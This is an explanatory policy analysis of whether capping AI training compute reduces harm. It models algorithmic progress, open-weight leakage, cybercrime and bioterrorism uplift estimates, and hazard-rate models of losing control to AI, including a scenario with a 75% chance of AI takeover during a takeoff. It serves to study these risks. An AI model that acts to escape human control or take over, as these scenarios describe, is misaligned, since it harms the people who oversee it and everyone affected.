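However, among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett extrapolates that the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and at the same rate it would reach 10²⁵ about two and a half years later. Even then, the illustrative cap would restrict little research, because it applies to each run separately and a research project can spread its total over many runs.

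Other evidence suggests that g would fall under a cap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed known improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Much of the gap could come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs, an older architecture, grew from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one.

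Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, when extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. If so, much of the apparently steady invention came from running a few good ideas at ever larger scale, and a fixed cap would end that source of progress. Epoch AI calculates that these results imply efficiency improves 2.23-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP. If that rate applied in the illustration, it would take 5.7 years before a capped run could match today's largest run.

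The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP or below, so the extrapolation covers at least five orders of magnitude. They also provide little evidence about better data, which may explain a large share of recent gains. Scale also poorly explains the gains in models such as GPT-5, which improved without extra training compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that innovations depend on scale to very different degrees, which is a further reason to avoid a single value of g. It reports a 10- to 50-fold gain from the Transformer at large scale, but no training gain from multi-query attention, a later refinement.

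These findings are compatible with Barnett's. The Transformer took little compute to invent, but large training runs were needed to get its full benefit. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would do little to stop researchers from finding such ideas, but it would prevent developers from using them in training runs above the cap, so ideas that help only at that scale would be useless to them.

To hold capabilities constant, a government would have to keep lowering the cap. With g at 3, the illustrative cap would fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 10²³ after 4.2 years. A 10²³ FLOP run costs about $70,000 at the prices Heim and Koessler used, so the rule would by then cover many universities and small companies. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably also need to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

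### Forecasts with slower compute growth

One way to check the delay calculation is to ask how capabilities have followed compute in the past. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do this for the time horizon, a measure developed by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. In their model, it depends on training compute and efficiency, and efficiency depends on the compute available for experiments. In the long run, this gives

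growth of horizon = a × (growth of training compute + b × growth of experimental compute)

where a and b are constants. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than on the earlier trend. As in the table above, the delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

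The researchers tested this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope fitted the relationship between compute and horizon well, although the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They do not consider this evidence decisive because it comes from only two families.

A cap on single runs would stop the growth of training compute but not of experimental compute. If experimental compute kept growing fourfold a year and efficiency kept improving 3.5-fold a year, about the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate, the horizon would grow a little under half as fast as before, after the initial loss from smaller runs. If the limit also stopped the growth of experimental compute, efficiency gains would gradually slow too.

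The model treats experimental compute as the only constraint on research. It therefore leaves out the possibility that AI systems will do more of the research themselves, which would speed up progress and shorten the delays. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, expects limits on compute to have a smaller effect. They would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but developers would partly compensate by investing more in better algorithms.

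### Who gains from better efficiency

More efficient training benefits uncapped developers as well as capped ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more developers can afford a given capability, from a performance effect, where every developer gets more capability for the same money. Cheaper hardware adds to both effects. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

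Without a cap, the developers with the most compute are likely to discover a dangerous capability first, and smaller developers reach it later. Pilz and colleagues argue that governments could use the time in between to require the leading developers to report what they find. Those developers could also use their stronger models for defence, for example to repair software before weaker models can exploit it.

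A cap shortens that interval. Suppose a small developer can afford 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the illustrative cap, and g is 3. It would reach a capability just beyond today's largest run after 6.3 years, with or without the cap. Without the cap, the leaders would reach that capability now, so the world would have 6.3 years to prepare for the small developer. Under the cap, the leaders would take 4.2 years, which leaves a warning time of 2.1 years.

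The small developer would probably also be delayed, because it learns from the leaders' methods and models. The shorter warning matters most where defenders could have used the leaders' models. Pilz and colleagues suspect that biotechnology strongly favours attackers. If so, a later first arrival may be worth more than a longer warning.

Cheaper chips make a compute cap easier to evade, but they do not loosen it for developers who obey it, since the cap counts operations and not dollars. Pilz and colleagues report that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubles about every two years. Together with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of a given capability about 4.2-fold a year, or a hundredfold in 3.2 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more compute, including ever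 smaller clusters, or start with very broad coverage.

### Leakage across borders

A national cap does not bind foreign developers, and even an international one would not cover states that don't join. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window*, smuggled chips could disappear from official records, and governments that expect a ban might stockpile hardware. Developers might also learn to spread one training run over many small clusters that nobody monitors. For now, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes enforcement easier.

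How quickly harm moves abroad depends on how much foreign developers rely on the leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so if the leader stops, the follower needs more than six months to catch up. Gan takes the six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from an example by the AI Futures Project and calculates from them that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, though nobody has measured that share directly.

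Once the follower has passed the stopped leader, it has nobody to learn from, so it advances at about 13% of the leader's full speed for the same capability and date. Like ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese developers, this suggests that a limit also slows rivals it does not bind. The result changes if the rivals are more equal. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind and relies only on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months.

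Gan also shows how a domestic rule can increase total harm. In this scenario, which is an illustration, not a forecast, a race between the two countries carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's models when nobody else is racing, but raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe to 97% when the follower is racing. The ceiling slows the leader late in the process, when models are most dangerous, and the follower then reaches a similar level after less safety research.

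A 12-month pause by the leader does much better, lowering the worldwide chance to 29% if the leader uses the time for safety research. But this result assumes that the danger from both countries ends when the first completes its development, for example because it can then defend against the other. If the follower's development is also completed, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on what happens to the follower's programme, which an analysis of domestic harm would leave out.

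A government can reduce leakage by combining a limit with better protection of research. When Gan halves the rate of diffusion, the follower's catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as restrictions on chip exports might do, raises the catch-up time to 13.3 months.

### Open-weight models

Leakage becomes much faster when a developer outside the limit publishes a model's weights, the parameters needed to run it. Pilz and colleagues call the resulting spread irreversible. A cap on training does not stop people from using a published model. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

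For misuse, the delay therefore ends when capped developers reach a capability or when somebody outside the cap publishes it, whichever comes first. Suppose that outside developers are 14 months behind the uncapped baseline, the upper end of ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese developers who cannot follow American ones, and that they publish their weights immediately. A capability otherwise due in one year then becomes available to everyone after about 2.2 years. With g at 3, capped developers would not have reached it for 6.7 years. The effective delay falls from 5.7 years to 1.2, so an estimate that ignores open weights would overstate the delay almost fivefold.

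This assumes that the outside developers have enough hardware. With the same assumed growth rates, they would need a run of about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 140 times the cap. The delay would be longer if chip shortages or export controls prevented such a run, or if the developers kept their best models closed.

Some open-weight models are already below the illustrative cap. The full version of MIRI's analysis cites an Epoch AI estimate that training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a leading open model released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than 40% of the cap. The cap would not have prevented this model, and people could continue to improve it with new methods.

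### When the limit ends

A temporary cap has a smaller effect than the table suggests, because developers can catch up as soon as it ends. Companies would probably keep buying chips to serve their customers, and researchers would keep finding better methods. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months during a pause, so a leader that restarts after two years has 16 times the compute it had when it stopped.

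If the illustrative cap lasts four years and the hardware available for a single run grows fivefold each year, the largest possible run will jump from 10²⁵ to about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP when the cap ends, a factor of more than 60,000. Even if nobody built larger clusters during the cap, the jump would be a factor of 100.

In the first case, developers return to the baseline as soon as they have trained a new model. A capability that would have arrived in year one is then three years late, one from year three is one year late, and one from year five is hardly delayed. If new capabilities would have arrived evenly over the four years, their average delay is about two years. The delayed capabilities then arrive almost together, which gives defenders little time to adapt to each.

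The jump could be smaller. Companies might buy fewer chips if they could not use them for large training runs, and after four years of small runs their engineers would have less experience with large ones. If many efficiency gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, developers would also need time to learn which of their new methods still work in much larger models.

Governments could spread out the jump by raising the cap in steps. If the illustrative cap rose tenfold every six months, it would take about 3.7 years to catch up with hardware that kept growing fivefold a year. This would delay later capabilities for longer and give regulators a chance to test models at each step, but it would also prolong the loss of benefits from better models. Whether the extra time lowers the risk of losing control depends on how much safety research developers do in the meantime.

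## Estimating harm from misuse, one type of attack at a time

To estimate the harm a delay avoids, an analyst needs to know how much harm the delayed capability would add each year. For misuse, analysts usually estimate this separately for each type of attack, such as phishing or ransomware, because the attackers, success rates and damage differ between types.

### The expected-harm formula

For one type of attack, expected harm per year is

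expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. The analyst calculates this once for a world in which attackers have the AI capability and once for a world in which they don't, then subtracts. The total is the sum of these differences over all types of attack:

added harm = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

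The subscript 1 means with the capability and 0 means without it.

In a hypothetical case, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. With AI, they make 1,300 attempts and 3% succeed, so the expected harm rises to $195 million. The extra attempts alone would have added $30 million, and the higher success rate alone would have added $50 million. The remaining $15 million comes from the higher success rate on the extra attempts.

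Uplift is how much using an AI model increases a person's chance of causing harm. Uplift experiments mostly provide evidence about P. In the invented case, an analyst who measured only the change in P would miss almost half of the added harm.

The baseline for estimating the harm a compute limit avoids is the world under that limit, where attackers still have all of today's models. Most published estimates compare AI with no AI at all, so their totals are usually too high to use directly as avoided harm.

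### Success as a chain of stages

Like the earlier twenty-step task, most serious attacks succeed only if the attacker completes every stage. The probability of success is then a product of conditional probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here p₂ is the chance of completing the second stage given that the attacker completed the first, and so on. With five stages at 50% each, an attempt succeeds 3% of the time. If AI makes one stage certain, the success rate rises to 6%. If AI instead raises every stage to 70%, the success rate is 17%, so moderate help with every stage can matter more than complete help with one. If one stage succeeds only 1% of the time, the whole attempt succeeds at most 1% of the time, however much AI helps with the others.

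The probabilities have to be conditional because skill carries over from one stage to the next. Suppose an attack has three stages, and half of all attackers are experts who complete any stage 90% of the time, while the other half are beginners who complete it 10% of the time. The average for each stage is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. The true success rate is 36.5%, because almost everyone who reaches the later stages is an expert.

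Attackers can also complete some stages in more than one way. If an attacker can try two independent routes with success chances of 10% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. An analyst who models only one route underestimates the attacker's chance of completing the stage.

### Where the method comes from

Nuclear and aviation engineers have long calculated risk in this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapted the approach to AI in six steps. The analyst first chooses scenarios by attacker, target and method, then breaks each one into four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per success. Third, the analyst estimates these factors for attacks made without AI. The analyst then picks indicators of what a model can do, such as test scores,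 and asks experts how each factor would change at a given score. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had already shown on a small scale how to turn scores into probabilities this way.

Each expert gives a most likely value and a range for every factor. In the last step, a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values together, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The result is a distribution of possible yearly damage, so the analyst can state, for example, the chance that it exceeds a billion dollars.

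*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI on one kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates at scale. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

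The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities of success. They also disagreed more when the test tasks were harder, which is a problem for estimates about models more capable than today's. The simulated experts often predicted less uplift in the quantities than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

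### Cybercrime

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to cybercrime as a whole in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They try to express AI companies' differing definitions of dangerous cyber capabilities in a common unit, expected harm per year, and present the results as an illustration of the method, not a forecast.

The calculation starts from the harm cybercrime does without AI, which the paper sets at $500 billion a year. This figure comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which reviews 27 earlier estimates ranging from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. It scales up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world, then adds spending on defence. Individuals lose about $200 billion a year, businesses lose another $200 billion including the cost of responding to attacks, and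 additional defence costs about $100 billion. The total has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

The total leaves out stolen intellectual property, lost business and damaged reputations, which are harder to measure. It is still about 30 times the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024. The defence spending is hard to fit into the formula, because companies pay for it whether or not an attack succeeds.

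Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack and estimate what AI adds to each. Their reference model is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, and they assume anyone can use it through a public interface. The table groups the ten types into five.

| Type of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Yearly harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing for accounts, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
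| Business email fraud, ransomware against smaller firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks through unknown software flaws or suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or at national scale | $30 billion | less than $0.1 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

For account phishing, the paper assumes 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cause $10,000 of harm each, or $80 billion a year. It assumes that AI adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 12% × $10,000, or $19.2 billion a year.

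This calculation counts only the new attempts, although existing criminals could use the same model. If they also reached the success rates the paper gives new attempts in the first three rows of the table, the full formula would give an added harm of about $164 billion. The central result is therefore too low if AI helps experienced criminals as much as it helps new ones.

Almost three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from common, low-skill crime. The estimate for large companies is based on a test in which a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, so Anterola and colleagues set the success rate of AI-assisted attacks on large companies at 60%. Multiplying their own stage-by-stage probabilities for such an attack gives only 8.4%. They point out this sevenfold gap but don't resolve it. Using the lower figure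 would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

The differences between models are more useful than the total for evaluating a compute limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished the same test in 2 of 10 attempts, would add $55.9 billion, and a model that never finished it would add $49.9 billion. Going from zero completed attacks in ten to six therefore adds $18 billion a year. A limit that prevented only this improvement would not avoid the other $49.9 billion, because criminals could commit the simpler crimes with weaker models.

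### Which cyber inputs are the authors' own

Only a few of the inputs come from outside evidence, mainly the $500 billion total and the results of the network test. Anterola and colleagues chose the rest and call them priors, meaning starting assumptions that better data should replace. They picked the number of attempts, success rates and damage for each type of attack so that the ten results would sum to $500 billion, so low-skill crime's large share of the total is a modelling choice. They also chose how much AI increases the number of attempts. The paper uses a single value for each input and leaves out the simulation step that Murray and colleagues recommend, so it gives no uncertainty interval for its overall estimate.

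The model also omits any benefit of AI to defenders, who can use the same systems to find flaws and detect fraud. If better defence cancelled half of the harm that AI adds through low-skill crime, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If it cancelled all of that harm, the total would fall to about $18 billion.

Adding up the harm from each type of attack can count some of it twice, because stealing passwords is often the first stage of a ransomware attack. The model's estimate of the number of attempts may also be too low. It assumes a percentage increase on what human criminals do now, but a criminal with autonomous AI agents could launch far more attacks than any person could alone.

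Later data will not easily settle these questions. An increase of $67.9 billion is about 14% of the $500 billion, well within the uncertainty about how much cybercrime costs today. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody could detect such an increase directly in the damage figures. They suggest watching more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in how many people fraud operations hire.

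A model of a single type of attack is easier to examine. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* covers self-spreading, data-destroying programs like WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused worldwide disruption in 2017. It treats attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage separately, drawing on past cases and a pilot survey of experts and forecasters. It finds that the main obstacle is a rare kind of exploit, and examines a scenario in which AI allows a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop one. Critics can dispute that assumption on its own, whereas changing one row of the ten-part cybercrime model means changing the others to keep the total at $500 billion.

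### How release conditions change the result

The harm a model does depends on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier that is 1 for public access, 2 for open weights and much smaller for restricted access.

| Who can use the model | Harm added per year | If cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
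| Anyone can use it through a public interface | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | less than $0.01 billion | less than $0.01 billion |

Downloadable weights get the highest multiplier because users can remove the safeguards and build the model into automated tools. The figure for vetted users depends on who passes the vetting. The paper assumes that vetted users do 0.1% as much harm as the public in the lowest tier of attackers, but 9% as much in the highest tier, because states can pose as legitimate customers.

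None of these multipliers comes from a measurement. To replace them with measured values, auditors would need to know how often vetting fails, how often users get around the filters, and how well developers protect the weights from theft. The paper makes a strong claim only about public access, which by its estimate adds more than $1 billion a year in harm even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion. The $1 billion threshold comes from California's AI safety law, which applies it to a single incident, whereas most of the modelled harm comes from many small crimes.

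### Why the biological estimate has no number

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological attacks, with deaths in place of dollars, but decline to calculate a result. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that N is effectively zero. Nobody has observed P for a complete attack of this kind, and h is a hypothetical number of deaths. The model therefore can't be checked against outcomes, as it can for cybercrime, where new data can eventually correct a bad estimate.

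AI models do very well on questions about planning an attack, which is mostly a matter of information. There are few good tests of how much they help with later stages, which depend on materials, equipment and practical skill. If those stages remain very difficult, even perfect help with planning barely changes the product of the stages' probabilities. The authors consider this reassurance temporary, because laboratory automation and specialised design tools could make the practical stages easier too. Some stages also have several possible routes, so simply multiplying the probabilities understates the chance of success.

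Measurements of uplift are limited. The paper cites a 2024 RAND exercise that found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams using AI and those of teams using only the internet. In Anthropic's trials with experts, help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied the scores of written protocols by 1.82 and help from Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, but Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. These trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the differences between models may be noise.

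To set a threshold, Anterola and colleagues would want experts to estimate a range of uplift for each stage and pay most attention to the practical stages that now stop most attempts. No such set of estimates exists yet.

### Expert forecasts of epidemic risk

Other researchers have asked experts for the overall probability instead of building it up from stages. The 2025 survey summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, under various assumptions about AI.

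| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards include protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model answer forbidden questions, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The experts estimated that these measures would remove about nine tenths of the increase. The generalist forecasters gave similar estimates of the effect of AI capabilities.

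Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025. The illustrative cap would not remove that ability, so it could avoid only the risk from capabilities that no available model has yet.

To estimate harm, the probability of an attack must be converted into expected deaths. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a case in which AI raises the share of science graduates who can synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the paper equates with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

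Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.85%). The survey's rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is a larger change in probability, but at the minimum of 100,000 deaths per epidemic it implies only 1,200 expected deaths a year. This estimate is ten times lower because it assumes a much smaller epidemic. Such averages depend heavily on rare, very large events, and the probabilities are only as reliable as the experts' judgement.

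### A laboratory trial with novices

The best direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners with practical biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that model the work of producing a virus in a laboratory. The researchers assessing the results did not know which group each participant was in.

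The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small for such a difficult sequence. Its designers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and forecasters in a companion survey had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

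Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate for a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. They also succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

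The trial gives some reason to doubt the survey's link between test scores and risk. The median expert expected the yearly risk of an epidemic to rise fivefold if AI matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test. The trial included OpenAI's o3, which had reached that level, yet AI did not clearly improve the main outcome, and the pooled interval excludes a fivefold effect on a typical task. The experts could still be right if AI mainly helps people with more training, or if it leads more people to try. A trial of recruited novices would not detect either effect.

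The result is also below the gain assumed in the bioterrorism report. A rough interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher, so a 10-point gain looks unlikely for these models and tasks. But participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and newer models may help more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

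### Applying the estimates to the cap

Suppose that the capability withheld by the illustrative cap would add $50 billion a year in cyber harm, that the cap delays it by two years, and that a quarter of the harm leaks to developers outside the cap. The avoided harm is then

$50 billion × 2 × (1 − 0.25) = $75 billion

All three inputs are assumptions. The two-year delay matches the earlier result for the next step in capability if algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. The calculation ignores discounting and assumes that the delay prevents the same amount of harm each year.

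The $50 billion is less than the $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues attribute to AI as a whole, but almost three times the $18 billion difference between their strongest model and one that cannot complete the network test. That makes it high for a single advance, unless the advance also makes common crimes much easier or helps experienced criminals as much as new ones.

The table below changes one assumption at a time. The changes in access and in the cost of cybercrime use the proportions in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. The delays come from the earlier calculations for the cap, and the leakage values are invented.

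| Changed assumption | Avoided harm |
|---|---|
| None | $75 billion |
| The capability adds $18 billion a year | $27 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion or $1 trillion a year | $15 billion or $150 billion |
| The delay is 1.5 or 5.7 years | $56 billion or $214 billion |
| Three quarters of the harm leaks, or none | $25 billion or $100 billion |
| The developer would have published the weights | $150 billion |
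| The developer would have admitted only vetted users | $0.35 billion |

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling the yearly harm has the same effect as doubling the delay, and the input with the widest plausible range affects the estimate most. Here, that input is who could use the model if there were no cap. Restricting it to vetted users divides the avoided harm by about 200, because vetting would already prevent most of the harm that the cap would. That range comes from unmeasured multipliers, so better evidence on how well vetting works could narrow the estimate more than another survey of cybercrime losses.

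For biology, the same calculation gives expected deaths. Suppose the cap again causes a two-year delay, this time to a capability that would let half of non-experts synthesise influenza virus, and a quarter of the harm still occurs. The median expert's estimates imply that the capability would raise yearly risk by 0.95 percentage points without safeguards and 0.1 points with them.

| Assumed deaths per epidemic | Deaths avoided, no safeguards | Deaths avoided, with safeguards |
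|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,425 | 150 |
| 1.4 million | about 20,000 | 2,100 |

If preventing one death is worth $10 million, as assumed earlier, these results range from $1.5 billion to about $200 billion. The size of the epidemic accounts for a factor of 14 in this range, and the safeguards for a factor of nearly 10. The figures with safeguards may be slightly low, because screening orders for synthetic DNA would probably also reduce the risk without AI, so the cap could prevent more of the remaining risk.

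Safeguards can also fail. If someone steals the weights of a model reserved for vetted users, the yearly harm from it could rise towards the open-weight figure. A cap would have avoided that harm because the model would not have been trained.

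## Estimating the risk of losing control over time

A compute limit might also lower the chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The misuse formula, which multiplies the number of attacks by their success rate and damage, does not suit this risk. Nobody attempts a loss of control the way criminals attempt fraud, so there are no attempts to count and no past cases from which to calculate a success rate. An irreversible loss of control can also happen only once, unlike ransomware attacks, which can hit the same company twice in a year.

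Analysts use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. This rate can rise as models become more capable and fall as developers learn to make them safer.

### From a hazard rate to a probability

Hazard rates add up over time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month that lasts for a year, which makes a cumulative hazard H of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe over the year is

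P = 1 − e^(−H)

or about 11%. The two numbers are close when H is small, but a cumulative hazard of 2 means a probability of 86%.

The 75% chance of an AI takeover in the AI Futures Project's example corresponds to an H of 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. That example covers an 18-month "takeoff", from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the hazard were constant over those months, it would be 0.077 a month.

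The amount of risk avoided by a given proportional cut in hazard depends on the baseline risk. Halving an H of 1.386 lowers the probability from 75% to 50%, a difference of 25 percentage points. If the probability starts at 25%, halving H lowers it to 13%, a difference of 12 points. Estimating the risk a limit avoids therefore requires knowing both the baseline risk and the share of the hazard the limit removes.

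Hazards from different developers also add up. If domestic developers account for 1.0 of the 1.386 and foreign developers for the rest, a limit that eliminated only the domestic hazard would leave a 32% chance of catastrophe.

### State risk and step risk

State risk grows with the time spent at a given level of capability, because a model that runs for longer has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes with each advance to a higher level, however fast, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model. Gan compares AI development to a mountain climb, in which each day spent high up and each stretch climbed are dangerous.

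Slowing down increases state risk because developers spend more time at each level, but it leaves step risk unchanged. Suppose the cumulative hazard of 1.386 is split equally between state risk and step risk, at 0.693 each. If development takes twice as long and nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime, state risk doubles to 1.386. The total hazard then rises to 2.079, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to 87.5%.

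Developers might also use the extra time to make their models safer. If this work halves both kinds of hazard throughout, the total falls to 1.040 and the probability to about 65%. The table shows how these results change with the mix of risks.

| State risk as a share of the original hazard | Twice the time, no new knowledge | Twice the time, all hazard halved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% |
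| Half | 87.5% | 65% |
| All | 94% | 75% |

More generally, let w be the share of state risk, n the factor by which development takes longer, and q the fraction of hazard that remains after new safety knowledge. Slowing down raises the risk if

q × (1 − w + n × w) > 1

With equal shares and twice the time, this happens if q is more than two thirds, so the delay helps only if new knowledge removes more than a third of the hazard. In practice, it would have to remove a larger share of the later hazard, because knowledge accumulates gradually and gives little protection at the start.

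### Stopping short of the dangerous range

These calculations assume that developers pass through the same levels of capability, only more slowly. A limit that holds capability below the dangerous range has a different effect, because time spent there adds little state risk.

In Gan's version of the AI Futures Project's example, the full-speed hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start of the takeoff to 1.20 a month at the end, with three quarters of the total hazard falling in the last three months. Half of the hazard at every point is step risk, which stops when development stops, but the other half continues during a pause. A year's pause that produced no new safety knowledge would therefore carry a 2.8% chance of catastrophe at the start of the takeoff, and would make catastrophe almost certain just before the end.

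A limit that kept capability at the starting level permanently would prevent the later hazard, but a fixed cap only delays it. If developers waited for a year at the start, learned nothing and then continued as before, the total probability of losing control would be about 76%, slightly higher than without the wait. Yet an analyst who counted only the first 18 months would see the probability fall from 75% to about 7%. Whether the wait avoids harm or postpones it depends on what people learn during that year.

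### Gan's model of safety research

To estimate this effect, analysts have to model how safety knowledge grows. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, does so for a single AI company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Their shares are x, s and i:

x + s + i = 1

Capability F rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, at the rate

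growth of capability = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. The function φ(F) is how much a model of capability F speeds up research, and Gan assumes this speedup grows tenfold over the takeoff. If ε is one half, halving the research share slows progress at a given date and capability to 71% of its former pace. The cut would delay the end of the takeoff by only about four months, from month 18 to month 22, because compute keeps growing.

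Safety knowledge S grows at the rate

growth of knowledge = σ × (½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 0.05))

where σ is the amount that a month of work adds when safety research has its usual 5% of compute. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the company learns from studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share to 10% increases learning by only about a fifth.

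The hazard rate combines all of this:

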